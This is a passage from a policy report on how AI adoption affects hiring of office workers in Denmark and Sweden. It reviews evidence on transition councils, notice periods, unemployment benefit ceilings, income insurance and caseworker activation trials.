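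Timing explains some of the difference between the studies, since the gap that Bonin and colleagues measured almost doubled during 2025. But the gap was already about 6 percent around when Humlum and Vestergaard's data end, well outside their 2 percent limit.

The studies also compared different groups. Bonin and colleagues compared firms that used AI in 2023 with firms that reported no AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison workplaces did not encourage chatbots, but about 40 percent of workers had tried them at work even where employers also offered no tools or training. Some of the workplaces that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 had presumably only just started. Chatbot use in the comparison workplaces and these recent starts would both make any effect look smaller. Averaging across employers of all sizes could also hide an effect that occurs only in firms with fewer than 100 staff.

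A comparison of adopters with non-adopters can't detect a change that affects both. If firms without AI stopped hiring juniors because they expected to need fewer of them, the estimated effect of adoption would be too small. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible reason for the decline in early-career jobs, but they think the effects on non-adopters were small, partly because the 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark remained stable at 20 percent.

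Both studies found that pay and employment hardly changed for people who already had jobs. Their findings on hiring differ, and differences in method may not fully explain why. The central bank's estimate is the better guide to late 2025, because the adopters it covers had used AI for longer. But Humlum and Vestergaard's results are a good reason not to treat 11 percent as a precise measure of AI's effect. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, using data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States, also found no fall in employment at European firms that adopted AI. They found that AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent.

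### White-collar unemployment in Sweden

The Swedish figures look worse, but they coincide with a downturn. The Swedish Trade Union Confederation, LO, matched unemployment records for 369 occupations with the exposure index. *Sweden's White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* (Farrahi and Enfeldt, 2026) reports that between November 2022 and July 2026 the number of registered unemployed people rose by 45 percent in white-collar occupations and fell by 6 percent in blue-collar ones. In previous downturns, blue-collar workers had suffered most.

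Unemployment also rose more in white-collar occupations with higher exposure. When LO divided all occupations into four groups by exposure, white-collar unemployment increased by 10 percent in the second-lowest group, 41 percent in the next and 47 percent in the most exposed. LO's *AI och arbetsmarknaden* reports that nearly all of the rise in unemployment was in the more exposed white-collar occupations, but a large share would be expected there because about 90 percent of white-collar workers are in the two most exposed groups.

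According to LO, new vacancies fell by about 49 percent in white-collar occupations and 28 percent in blue-collar ones. The white-collar drop may be the most worrying figure for displaced office workers, since recovery from earlier shocks depended largely on whether neighbouring occupations were hiring. LO separates vacancies only into white-collar and blue-collar jobs, so it is not possible to tell from its figures whether demand fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI.

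Farrahi and Enfeldt warn against treating any of this as proof that AI caused the unemployment, because generative AI arrived during an economic downturn, when interest rates were rising. Lodefalk and colleagues used timing to separate the effect of AI from that of economic conditions. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. If AI had caused the fall in hiring, job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI should have begun to decline relative to those for other occupations only after ChatGPT's launch.

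Across 4.6 million job advertisements, those for the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12 percent relative to others between the interest rate rise and ChatGPT's launch. They fell by about another 6 percent after the launch, which is small enough to be due to chance. Interest rates therefore seem to explain more of the decline than AI does. However, this result depends partly on how exposure is measured. With another common index, more of the decline comes after the launch.

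Differences between age groups give stronger reason to suspect AI. Lodefalk and colleagues compared occupations within the same employer, which removes the effect of downturns that hit the whole employer. By early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3 percent.

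This evidence is not conclusive either. The researchers did not know which employers used AI, and employment trends already differed somewhat between the age groups before ChatGPT was released. Sweden's last-in, first-out rule could also explain some of the pattern. A study with the same design found no such effect in Finland.

There is little sign that AI is causing many dismissals. TRR's *AI:s påverkan på uppsägningar av tjänstemän under 2023–2025* (2026) covers dismissed white-collar workers who sought help from that transition council. The number from occupations highly exposed to AI rose from 8,200 in 2023 to 11,000 in 2025, but their share fell from 60 to 58 percent because the number from less exposed occupations rose faster. If AI had been a major cause of dismissals, that share should have grown.

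*Unionen* (2026), an article in Kollega, the magazine of the white-collar union Unionen, reported in November that jobs in occupations exposed to AI were declining and that companies which had introduced AI planned more cuts than other companies. The cuts were only planned, however, and Sweden's weak economy may have contributed to the decline in jobs. Arbetsförmedlingen's *Labour market outlook spring 2026* (2026), from the public employment service, described a subdued labour market and forecast only a gradual fall in unemployment. If hiring picked up everywhere except in the most exposed occupations, the downturn would no longer be a plausible explanation for their decline.

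### What is difficult about this pattern for labour market policy

Danish and Swedish support for displaced workers starts when someone is dismissed or registers as unemployed. When a firm leaves a post empty, nobody is given notice and the redundancy statistics don't record it. The person who would have got the job loses out. That might be a new graduate or the Copenhagen claims handler, even if her own dismissal had nothing to do with AI.

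Young graduates depend most on new hiring, but they do not count as displaced workers because they have no established job to lose. Tang reports that nearly a third of Swedish IT graduates now have to work outside their field, and that employers increasingly prefer experienced specialists as AI takes over routine programming. If this continues, employers may later run short of experienced staff, because juniors used to learn the work partly by doing its simpler tasks.

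AI also affects many occupations at once. The Danish textile clerks recovered by moving to similar work for service companies, but such work is now likely to be exposed to AI too. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users who changed occupation between late 2022 and late 2024 moved, on average, to better-paid occupations with even higher AI exposure. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but they would be more vulnerable if AI began to replace workers in their new occupations. Avoiding exposed occupations would have meant giving up some of the best opportunities.

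The skills employers want are also changing within occupations. Kjeldsen's *AI og effekten på jobs, kompetencekrav og løn* summarises research in which AI mainly changed the mix of tasks in exposed jobs and had large, uneven effects on pay and skill requirements. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 35 percent of the new tasks AI created involved checking its output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26 percent involved fitting AI into the workplace. Someone who checks automated claims decisions still needs to understand insurance, so experienced claims handlers may keep part of their advantage for now.

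It is harder to say what a newcomer should learn. Sweden already has the second-largest unmet demand for new skills among 36 countries, by a measure that Tang cites, largely because its education system produces too few graduates with those skills. The best AI score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months, less time than many vocational programmes take.

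## Help that begins before the job ends

Swedish transition councils aim to reach people while they still have a job. Help during the notice period, when people still receive a salary, could prevent unemployment altogether instead of shortening it. Most of the people the councils help do find work, but there is much less evidence that the help is the reason.

### How a transition council works

White-collar workers pushed for the first council in the 1970s because they considered the public employment service inadequate for people changing jobs. According to the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, later councils followed in 1990 for central government staff, in 2004 for blue-collar workers in private firms and in 2012 for municipal staff.

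Employers pay for the councils through a fee, typically about 0.3 percent of their wage bill, according to Andersson (2018) in *Early counselling of displaced workers*. They pay it every year, whether or not they dismiss anyone, so a firm saves almost nothing by keeping its staff away from the council.

According to Andersson, between 2006 and 2012 TSL, the council for private-sector blue-collar workers, helped workers who were made redundant from permanent jobs of at least 16 hours a week and had spent the past 12 months with employers in the scheme. They did not have to belong to a union. The employer and the union applied on the workers' behalf and chose a coaching firm from an approved list.

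More than 85 percent of the participants in Andersson's sample started before their last day at work. Workers first attended an information meeting, and those who wanted help signed up at a second one. A coach then helped them work out which jobs they could do, write a CV and applications, and practise for interviews. TSL rarely paid for courses in those years. The coaching firm received about SEK 22,000 per person, and half of the participants in a TSL survey had met their coach no more than three times. Employers decided whether participants could attend during working hours, and this was easier to arrange for an electrician than for someone on an assembly line.

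The coaches did not police benefit claims, and nobody had to take part. The threat effect that may partly explain the success of Danish activation is therefore unlikely here. Coaching can work only by helping people search better or choose more suitable jobs.

### The 2022 reform

In October 2022 Sweden loosened its dismissal rules and widened the right to support. The reform let all employers exempt three people from the last-in, first-out order. Before, only employers with up to ten employees could exempt anyone, and they could exempt two people. Employees who contested a dismissal also used to keep their jobs until a court had ruled, but now they normally do not.

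In return, many more people gained a right to help. Kammarkollegiet's *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet*, a February 2026 follow-up by the government agency that oversees the new support, describes two kinds of help. Transition support lasts up to a year and is for people who lose a job through redundancy, illness or the end of a fixed-term contract. Skills support is for people who still have a job, and includes careers advice and formal recognition of what they already know. The reform also introduced study support for people in mid-career. By 2025, 47 percent of employed people had heard of it, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Omställningsindikatorn* (2025).

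Kammarkollegiet runs a public scheme for people whose employers have no collective agreement, and compensates employers that already pay for a council. The public scheme offers only the basic package, while the councils can add whatever their agreements provide, such as help as soon as redundancies seem likely, support for longer than a year, or extra money. An office worker without a collective agreement can't get transition support until she has been given notice.

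### What happened to the people who got help

About 111,000 people started transition support between October 2022 and September 2025, around 90 percent of them because of redundancy. Kammarkollegiet reports that 81 percent came from companies outside finance and 6 percent from municipalities. The largest group worked in services, which includes transport, hotels, IT, law and accounting. The next largest worked in manufacturing and mining.

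In 2024, only 217 of about 44,000 participants came from finance and insurance workplaces. The monthly registers do not record occupation, so Kammarkollegiet could not separate bookkeepers from bus drivers, for example.

People who became redundant typically started support 64 to 78 days before their last day at work, and about 30 percent were still receiving it a year later. When the councils recorded how the support had ended, 37 to 41 percent of participants had a permanent job, 13 to 16 percent had a temporary one and 5 to 7 percent were studying.

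| People who started transition support in 2023 | First month | 12 months later | 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| Unemployed, as a share of the labour force | 6% | 20% | 15% |

The last column covers only the third of participants whom the agency could follow for two years. Unemployment rises at first because most people start the support while still employed, and it peaks about seven months in. About half of those who became redundant never became unemployed, although some of them had retired or fallen ill.

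Most people who found work seem to have stayed in similar kinds of work. Among service-sector participants who had a job a year later, about two-thirds were still in services. This works well as long as similar employers are hiring, but the councils' results could worsen quickly if AI reduced demand across office jobs.

Kammarkollegiet had no comparison group, so it could not estimate how much the councils' support contributed to the 73 percent employment rate. If 70 of every 100 participants would have been in work without help, the support raised the number by three, but if 73 would have been, it had no effect on employment.

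There are signs that many participants would have found work without the support. About 6 percent left in the first week, roughly three times the later weekly rate, and Kammarkollegiet suggests that some of these early leavers did not need help. Denmark has no transition councils, yet in the seven-country study of mass layoffs, Danes returned to work about as often as Swedes. TSL expected its coaching firms to get 70 percent of participants into work within a year. In a good year, the firms might have met that target even if their coaching had no effect.

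### Studies with a comparison group

Andersson's study was the first to estimate the effect of a transition council. It used TSL's 12-month rule, under which workers who had spent slightly more than a year with employers in the scheme could get coaching, while those just short of a year mostly could not. The two groups were otherwise similar. Andersson compared about 2,400 people on either side of the 12-month cutoff, all from layoffs of at least five people.

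Coaching had no detectable effect on whether people became unemployed, how long they were unemployed or how much they earned, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. The estimate for time unemployed was 22 extra days, with a margin of error from about 50 days fewer to 95 days more.

The coached workers did seem more likely to find a job that lasted at least 18 months. The estimated difference was 43 percentage points, and it came entirely from workers under 25. An effect that large is hard to believe after a few meetings, and it fell to 21 points when Andersson included people further from the 12-month cutoff. Coaching probably helped some young workers find more stable jobs, but it is unclear how much.

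Coached workers were also about 21 percentage points less likely to go into higher education in the second year. Advice to return quickly to work may be sensible for a warehouse worker in a temporary slump, but it could be a mistake for a bookkeeper whose occupation is disappearing.

These results come from blue-collar workers with short service, many of whom lost their jobs during the financial crisis. Someone who has spent 20 years with one insurer may need more help and gain more from it. Andersson also found some signs that coaching worked better in small layoffs than in large ones, though the differences could be due to chance. If they are real, perhaps the coaching firms had more time for each person in small layoffs.

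The evidence for notice itself is better. Many Swedish white-collar agreements give employees with long service up to six more months' notice once they turn 55. In *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024) compared white-collar workers just over that age with those just under it, in layoffs between 2005 and 2016.

Workers just over 55 got 2.6 months more notice than the younger group, which got 6.7 months. They spent about a month less out of work over the next two years and found new jobs just as soon after getting notice. Their pay fell by 6 percent in the new job, compared with 9 percent for the younger group. They earned 11 percent more in the calendar year after the notice, but this advantage had disappeared a year later.

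Some employers paid workers to leave earlier, so Cederlöf and colleagues could separate the effects of notice time and money. Each extra month of notice reduced time out of work by 0.6 months and raised pay in the next job by 1.7 percent. A severance payment of about one month's salary lengthened time out of work by 1.5 months and did not raise later pay. One reason for the difference is that people search more effectively while they have a job, by 12 to 25 percent in the study's main comparisons.

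Judging by revenue per worker, people under notice seem to produce about a third less. Employers also keep some jobs going longer than they otherwise would. After subtracting both costs, Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that the longer notice brought a net gain of about 30 percent of one month's pay per worker. The gain is modest, and the estimate comes from people in their fifties who already had long notice. The first few months of notice might be worth more, but the study did not test this, or whether workers with longer notice took jobs that others would have got.

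Much more intensive help may have lasting effects. The Swedish state gave exceptional support to workers from the LKAB iron mines, which cut jobs in 1983, and the Uddevalla shipyard, which closed in 1985. *Long‐term effects of public policy for displaced workers in Sweden* followed them until 1999 and found positive long-term effects, compared with people who lost their jobs in plant closures in 1987–88 and got no special support. But the comparison workers lost their jobs in different places and closer to the recession of the early 1990s, which may explain part of the difference.

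The case for early notice is stronger than the case for early advice. Andersson found no sign that coaching worked better when it started sooner. But early advice costs little, and in 2023 SNS recommended that help ideally start when workers are given notice, and that the councils and the public employment service coordinate more closely.

### What Denmark offers during notice

Danish office workers already get advance notice, which has better evidence behind it than advisers do. The Copenhagen claims handler gets four months, one more than Swedish law would guarantee her, although a Swedish collective agreement might give her more. She has no adviser during those months unless her employer or union provides one.

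Denmark has made an exception for large layoffs by setting aside public money that municipalities have used for job-search help and short courses during the notice period. The Danish trials covered people who were already unemployed, so they don't measure the effect of this help.

A Swedish council can help when a firm makes one person redundant, but special Danish support depends on the size of the layoff. The Danish rule could be a weakness if AI led many employers to make small cuts. For example, ten insurers with 300 staff each could dismiss 20 claims handlers apiece within a month. Two hundred people would be looking for similar jobs, but no insurer would have reached the threshold of 30 dismissals for a collective redundancy.

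The Swedish system recently faced a large local shock when the battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt. In the northern town of Skellefteå, the number of people starting transition support rose from 210 in 2023 to 2,104 in the first half of 2025, or about 5 percent of working-age residents. The councils evidently enrolled people quickly, but it is too early to know how many will find lasting work.

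### When nobody receives notice

Notice and transition support do nothing for the graduates whom firms no longer hire after adopting AI. Employers that need fewer juniors can also let temporary contracts run out. Workers on these contracts have been able to get transition support since 2022, but they make up only 3 to 7 percent of participants, compared with about 14 percent of all employees. Kammarkollegiet suggests that many don't know about the support or don't qualify for it. Those who do get it typically start the day after their job ends, so they miss the advantage of searching while employed.

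Skills support is the only part of the basic package that can reach permanent staff before an employer decides to cut their jobs. A claims handler could use it to plan a move while AI takes over parts of her work. About 7,000 people a year start skills support. Of those who had a job at the start, 83 percent were in work a year later, 11 percent were studying and 2 percent were unemployed. Selection bias probably explains much of this, because people who seek careers advice while employed tend to be motivated. The councils also told Kammarkollegiet that many participants came mainly because they needed a statement for a study support application.

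The larger problem is that people seldom look for a new job until they know they are losing the old one. In the survey data that Cederlöf and colleagues used, around 10 percent of employees were looking for work well before a layoff, and about 30 percent were looking once they had received notice. Existing staff get no such notice when their employer freezes hiring. The councils could contact people who still work in an occupation when its vacancies fall sharply, but nobody appears to have tested whether those people would respond.

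## Unemployment benefits and how well they cover office workers

When a displaced worker's notice period ends, unemployment benefits replace part of their salary. In Denmark and Sweden, benefits replace most of a low wage, but both countries cap the payment, and most office workers earn enough to reach the cap.

### The Danish rules

To qualify for benefits, the Copenhagen claims handler needs a year's membership of an insurance fund and earnings of at least DKK 286,632 over the past three years. That is the 2026 threshold in Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Vejledning om satser mv. på arbejdsløshedsforsikringens område 2026* (2025), the official list of rates. Her fund can count no more than DKK 23,886 from any one month, so even a highly paid newcomer needs a year of work.

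Danish unemployment funds pay 90 percent of earnings after deducting an 8 percent labour market contribution, or about 83 percent of gross pay, up to a ceiling of DKK 22,041 a month. Anyone who earned more than roughly DKK 26,600 a month therefore reaches the ceiling.

*Dagpengesatser 2024* (2026), a guide from the graduates' unemployment fund Magistrenes A-kasse, lists the main conditions for the higher benefit ceiling of DKK 26,198 in the first three months. Claimants need four unbroken years of membership and the equivalent of two years' full-time work in the past three.

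According to A-kasser.dk, each hour a claimant works adds two hours of benefits at the end, so claimants who find some work can extend their two years of benefits to three. This rule would suit people like the former textile machine operators, who kept moving in and out of short-lived jobs. Danes who never joined a fund can get only means-tested cash benefits, which are lower.

### The Swedish rules and the 2025 reform

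Since 1 October 2025, people in Sweden have qualified for unemployment benefits through past income instead of hours worked. They must have earned at least SEK 120,000 over the past 12 months, including at least SEK 11,000 in each of four months, according to IAF's *The Unemployment Insurance Ordinance (2024:1350)* (2025), a translation by the inspectorate that supervises the unemployment insurance funds.

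According to IAF's *The Unemployment Insurance Act (2024:506)* (2025), people who have been fund members for at least a year get 80 percent of their previous pay, and people who never joined get 50 percent. Pay above SEK 34,000 a month doesn't count. Someone who earned enough in at least 11 of the past 12 months gets 300 days of benefits, which last almost 14 months at 22 days a month. Eight to ten such months give 200 days, and four to seven give 100. Previously, everyone who qualified got at least 300 days, so the reform is harsh on office workers whose temporary contracts aren't renewed.

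The rate also falls faster than before. It drops to 70 percent after 100 days and 65 percent after 200. Farrahi (2025), in *Så funkar den nya a-kassan*, a guide from the union confederation LO, compares the old and new rules. Applying them to two illustrative salaries gives these monthly benefits before tax:

| Days of benefits | SEK 25,000 salary, old rules | SEK 25,000 salary, new rules | SEK 40,000 salary, old rules | SEK 40,000 salary, new rules |
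|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 26,400 | 27,200 |
| 101–200 | 20,000 | 17,500 | 22,000 | 23,800 |
| 201–300 | 17,500 | 16,250 | 22,000 | 22,100 |
| 301–400, in a programme | 16,250 | 15,000 | 22,000 | 18,000 |

The reform therefore cut benefits for low-paid workers, but slightly raised them for a typical clerk during the first 300 days. The clerk loses from the reform only if she is still out of work after that, when the public employment service can move her into a programme with its own payments. These payments keep falling by 5 percentage points every 100 days until they reach a floor of about SEK 8,000 a month. Someone whose occupation had disappeared would be much more likely to be out of work that long than someone laid off in an ordinary year.

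### How the ceiling reduces cover

The effective replacement rate is the share of previous pay that a claimant actually gets:

effective replacement rate = min(*r* × *w*, *c*) / *w*

Here *w* is previous monthly pay, *r* is the statutory rate and *c* is the maximum benefit. A Swedish clerk who earned SEK 40,000 a month would get SEK 32,000 at the 80 percent rate, but the maximum is SEK 27,200, so she gets 68 percent of her previous pay. A colleague who earned SEK 60,000 a month also gets SEK 27,200, which is 45 percent of his previous pay.

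The table below applies the formula to a low-paid worker, a clerk and a well-paid professional, using the 83 percent rate for Denmark. Salaries are in local currency, and a Danish krone is worth more than a Swedish krona, so the table compares workers within each country.

| Monthly pay | Denmark, months 1–3, with supplement | Denmark, after month 3 | Sweden, days 1–100 | Sweden, days 101–200 | Sweden, days 201–300 |
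|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 83% (no supplement) | 83% | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| 40,000 | 65% | 55% | 68% | 60% | 55% |
| 60,000 | 44% | 37% | 45% | 40% | 37% |

The ceiling lowers the clerk's cover by roughly 10 percentage points in Sweden and by up to 28 in Denmark. *Ny a-kassa* (2025), published by the white-collar union confederation TCO, estimates that the median full-time white-collar worker in Sweden earned SEK 46,800 a month in 2025 and would get 58 percent of that in unemployment benefits. Only 18 percent of full-time white-collar workers would get the full 80 percent of their pay. TCO is campaigning for a higher ceiling, but its figures follow directly from pay statistics and the benefit rules.

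Denmark adjusts its ceiling every January and raised it by 4.5 percent in 2026. Sweden's ceiling stays the same until the government raises it. It rose by 3 percent between 2020 and 2025, while median pay rose by about 16 percent. In *Trygghet när livet förändras*, Gerlach and Farrahi (2026) estimate that 65 percent of all Swedish employees now earn more than the ceiling covers.

These rates are before tax, and Sweden taxes benefits more heavily than wages. In Gerlach and Farrahi's example of a childcare worker who is unemployed for half the year, benefits replace about 77 percent of her pay before tax but only 70 percent after tax.

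### New graduates

The young graduates most affected by the fall in hiring also get the least from unemployment insurance. In Denmark they can claim without having worked. A childless graduate gets DKK 15,759 a month for three months, then DKK 10,838 if under 30 or DKK 13,690 if older. Parents get DKK 18,074. According to *Dagpenge til nyuddannede*, a guide from the union 3F, graduates can claim for one year, compared with two years for people who qualify through work.

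Swedish graduates cannot qualify for unemployment insurance through their studies. They may qualify if they earned enough from a job during their course, or if they worked before university, because funds can skip up to five years of completed full-time study when they look back at earnings. A graduate with no work history gets nothing from the insurance. Only about 40 percent of openly unemployed Swedes registered with the public employment service receive benefits based on previous pay, partly because so many people are new to the labour market.

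### Income insurance

Many Swedish office workers have extra cover for the part of their salary above the ceiling. TCO gives the example of a private-sector employee on the median white-collar salary, for whom state benefits replace a little under 60 percent of pay. If her employer has a collective agreement and she meets its conditions on age, length of service and pay, a payment under that agreement raises this to 70 percent. Income insurance from her union then raises it to 80 percent. If she does not qualify for the agreement payment, the insurance can cover the whole gap between state benefits and 80 percent.

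Basic income insurance usually comes with union membership, and members can pay for more. Naturvetarna's *How the new unemployment insurance and income insurance affect you* (2025) describes the policy offered by this union for science graduates. The policy raises members' benefits to 80 percent of salary for 100 days and 70 percent for the next 50, on salaries of up to SEK 100,000 a month. Members who buy a supplement are covered until day 300. A member earning SEK 60,000 a month would therefore get 80 percent of her pay for the first 100 days instead of 45 percent.

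Top-ups can make up for the ceiling, but since October 2025 they have not been able to make up for the falling rate. If a claimant's state benefit and top-up together exceed what the state would have paid without a ceiling, her fund deducts the excess from the state benefit. Danish unions and insurers also sell top-up policies, known as *lønsikring*.

Income insurance is cheap while few members are unemployed. Sweden's construction workers' union offers none, because its members have a high risk of unemployment and often earn more than the ceiling, which would make the cover too expensive. A union of bookkeepers or programmers could end up in the same position if AI put many of its members out of work at once. TCO warns that costs could rise sharply if unemployment increased quickly. Income insurance therefore protects members well in an ordinary layoff, but it is least secure when many people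 lose their jobs at once, as office workers may.

### Do shorter benefits get people back to work sooner?

Shorter benefit periods should speed up job finding, because people search harder or accept worse offers as their benefits run out. Denmark cut its benefit period from four years to two, but the effect on job finding is hard to isolate. Most unemployment spells are short, so few people would have reached a third year anyway, though some may have searched harder because they knew the limit was closer. Compulsory activation was already pushing people back to work.

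The cut affected people differently because social assistance is means-tested. When their insurance ran out, low-paid single people could fall back on fairly generous assistance, but an office worker with savings or a working partner could lose most of her support. She would have had a much stronger reason to find work before her benefits ended.

Kreiner and Svarer report that much deeper benefit cuts for a few groups, mainly people under 25, seem to have raised employment somewhat. Older office workers may respond differently because they have more experience in their occupation to lose than young people do.

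The Swedish reform was also meant to encourage people to find work faster. A year later, Akademikernas a-kassa, the insurance fund for graduates, concluded that it had not done so (Feldbaum 2026, *Nedtrappad a-kassa gav inte jobb snabbare*). This is weak evidence that incentives don't matter, because the reform did little to strengthen them for graduates. For anyone above the ceiling, the drop in monthly state benefits after day 100 shrank from SEK 4,400 to SEK 3,400, although the new limit on top-ups strengthened incentives for some members. The weak economy also made jobs harder to find.

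A tight limit makes most sense when suitable vacancies are plentiful and claimants are slow to take them. If AI reduced vacancies across office occupations, many claimants would reach the limit despite searching hard.

### What benefits can do in a fast shock

Benefits limit how much people have to cut their spending. Kreiner and Svarer cite research finding that Danes and Americans cut their spending by similar amounts when they lose the same amount of disposable income. Danes are better protected because they lose less income when they lose their jobs. Benefits kept the textile workers' average personal income almost unchanged, but a professional whose benefits replace 37 percent of her salary would have to rely on savings, a partner or income insurance.

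In TCO's example budget, a single parent working at the median white-collar salary has about SEK 7,900 a month left after paying for housing, the car and other necessities. On state benefits alone, the family is about SEK 7,700 short. With the agreement payment and income insurance, it just breaks even. A real family would probably cut back or move before running up such a deficit.

Benefits also support the economy, because people who lose their jobs can keep spending. The ceiling weakens this effect for well-paid people. If 1,000 Swedish clerks on SEK 40,000 a month became unemployed, they would lose SEK 40 million a month in pay and initially get SEK 27 million in state benefits. A thousand professionals on SEK 60,000 would lose SEK 60 million and get the same SEK 27 million. AI that displaced well-paid staff could therefore reduce spending by more than past layoffs of the same size.

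Benefits mainly give the claims handler time to find a job that uses her experience, instead of taking the first one available. This helps if other employers still want her skills, but a longer search is of little use if they are automating the same work. Benefits also don't compensate her if her next job pays less.

Swedish rules make it less risky to take a lower-paid job. Someone who loses that job within a year can usually go back to her unused benefit days, still based on her old salary. But benefits cover little retraining for a new occupation. A claimant can combine them with half-time study for up to 20 weeks, or with a short course for 15 benefit days, and usually needs other funding for anything longer.

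Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2025) found in *What Works for the Unemployed?* that courses in new skills helped unemployed Danes change occupation. The people they compared were all in the same benefit system, so the difference came from the courses.

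## Caseworker meetings and compulsory activation

Benefits give displaced workers time to search for a job, and Denmark and Sweden use caseworker meetings and compulsory programmes to shorten the search. Randomised trials in both countries suggest that frequent individual meetings help newly unemployed people find work sooner. The results for compulsory programmes are weaker, and there is little evidence that either measure moves people into new kinds of work.

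### How a meeting can speed up a job search

*Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Early Meetings and Activation* (Maibom, Rosholm and Svarer, 2017) describes what happens at a Danish caseworker meeting. The caseworker suggests where to look for jobs, helps with the CV, discusses what pay to expect and sometimes knows of a suitable vacancy. The caseworker also checks that the job seeker has applied for enough jobs, and can impose a sanction if not. They may also plan future programmes, which reminds the job seeker that compulsory activation is coming.

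A formula helps to separate the effects of help and pressure. If a job seeker sends *n* applications a month and each has a chance *s* of leading to a job, her chance of finding work that month is:

chance of a job = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

*Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2019) uses a function of this form to model Swedish job search. Monitoring and the threat effect mainly raise *n*, but they can also raise *s* if people apply for less attractive jobs that are easier to get. Information raises *s* directly, because a caseworker who knows the local employers can point out vacancies that suit the job seeker.

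People often respond to a meeting invitation before they receive any advice. In a Swedish trial that Maibom and colleagues cite, Hägglund found that an invitation raised the job-finding rate by 46 percent before the meeting was due. Those invited may have feared closer checks or taken the letter as a prompt to search. In an American trial by Black and colleagues, people at high risk of long-term unemployment who received similar invitations spent 2.2 fewer weeks unemployed and had higher incomes over the following year.

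The effect of a single meeting seems to fade, which is one reason to hold meetings often. Using Danish registers, van den Berg and colleagues found that people were most likely to leave unemployment in the week of a meeting, and that the effect tapered off over about eight weeks.

However, people can leave unemployment without finding work. In 1996 Britain introduced frequent meetings at which claimants had to document their job search. More people left unemployment, but mainly because they moved to incapacity benefits. Trials that measure time in work are therefore more informative than those that only count how many people stop claiming.

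### Quickly Back to Work

The Quickly Back to Work trial used day of birth to assign some newly unemployed people to an early job search course, frequent meetings and, after 18 weeks, a full-time programme. Kreiner and Svarer report that roughly half of the treatment group was still unemployed after ten weeks, compared with about 60 percent of the control group. The gap widened until about week 20, by which time the treatment had cut the number still unemployed by 30 percent. Graversen and van Ours (2006), in *How to Help Unemployed Find Jobs Quickly*, found that the median unemployment spell lasted 11.5 weeks in the treatment group and 14 weeks in the control group. The treatment group's job-finding rate was about 30 percent higher. According to Kreiner and Svarer, the Danish Economic Council estimated that the trial improved public finances by about DKK 15,000 per unemployed person, including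 saved benefits.

Most of the gap opened before the full-time programme began, so what people did in the programme cannot explain that part. The possible causes are the early course, the meetings and people's wish to avoid the programme.

Graversen and van Ours attributed the result mainly to more intensive contact with the employment service. Rosholm (2008), in *Experimental Evidence on the Nature of the Danish Employment Miracle*, found that no single activity appeared to be effective. But when Rosholm accounted for each person's estimated risk of having to take part in an activity, the difference between the groups disappeared in one county and became statistically insignificant in the other. This suggests that people responded to the stricter regime as a whole. It does not prove a threat effect, because the treatment group faced a higher risk of every activity at once, and the estimated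 risk could also reflect other things that changed for that group.

Travel distance provides a more direct test, because a longer journey makes a programme more unpleasant without making it more useful. In *How a Mandatory Activation Program Reduces Unemployment Durations*, Graversen and van Ours found that the trial had a larger effect on people who lived further from the activation site. They concluded that activation works mainly because it is compulsory and unemployed people dislike it. Studies of Danish and German registers are consistent with this, since people tend to leave unemployment faster as their risk of activation rises.

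Graversen and van Ours also found that the treatment did not affect the quality of the jobs people took. That is reassuring, because pressure could have pushed people into worse jobs. But the result may not hold outside a boom like that of 2005–06.

### The 2008 trials

Quickly Back to Work combined several measures, so the Danish authorities next tested some of them separately. Three trials covered people who became unemployed between February and July 2008. The control groups met a caseworker at least every three months and had to start a programme after nine months, or after six if they were under 30. The treatment groups got one addition each:

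- **Individual meetings:** a meeting with a caseworker every two weeks for the first 13 weeks.
- **Group meetings:** a weekly meeting with a caseworker and about ten other job seekers for the first 13 weeks.
- **Early activation:** a compulsory programme of at least 25 hours a week from week 14 to week 26.

Maibom and colleagues followed 4,730 people for about four and a half years. They left out immigrants, because the authorities sometimes record 1 January as an immigrant's birthday, which would have put too many of them in the control groups.

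| Trial | Region | Extra weeks in work | Gain to public budget per person | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual meetings | Copenhagen and Zealand | About 7 | €4,457 | €486 to €8,215 |
| Group meetings | Northern Jutland | About 5 | €2,539 | −€1,812 to €6,368 |
| Early activation | Aarhus | About 3 | €1,392 | −€2,485 to €4,856 |

Only individual meetings had a statistically significant effect. They increased time in work by 5 to 6 percent, although the estimate was no longer quite significant after the fourth year. They added only €47 per person to programme costs over the whole period, partly because people who found work did not need other programmes. The budget figures include saved benefits and extra tax, but not any effect on other job seekers.

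The trials are better evidence that individual meetings work than that they work better than the alternatives, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the participants differed between regions. About 30 percent of participants in Aarhus belonged to unemployment funds for university graduates, compared with 6 to 7 percent in the individual-meetings trial. Many graduates do work that AI can now do, but the Aarhus trial, which had the most graduates, tested early activation rather than meetings.

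Among men, the gain from meetings came mostly from staying longer in the next job. Men in the treatment groups did not find work noticeably faster. Better advice about which jobs to apply for is a more plausible explanation than a threat effect, which should make people take jobs sooner. The former textile machine operators lacked jobs that lasted.

The timing of the trials also offers some evidence on activation in a downturn. Danish hiring collapsed from the third quarter of 2008, so people who became unemployed in the spring had a better chance of finding work before their programme began than those who became unemployed in the summer. Maibom and colleagues found signs of a threat effect only among those who enrolled early, particularly men. This result is tentative, because most differences between subgroups were statistically insignificant. But it makes sense, since job seekers can avoid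 a programme by finding work only when employers are hiring.

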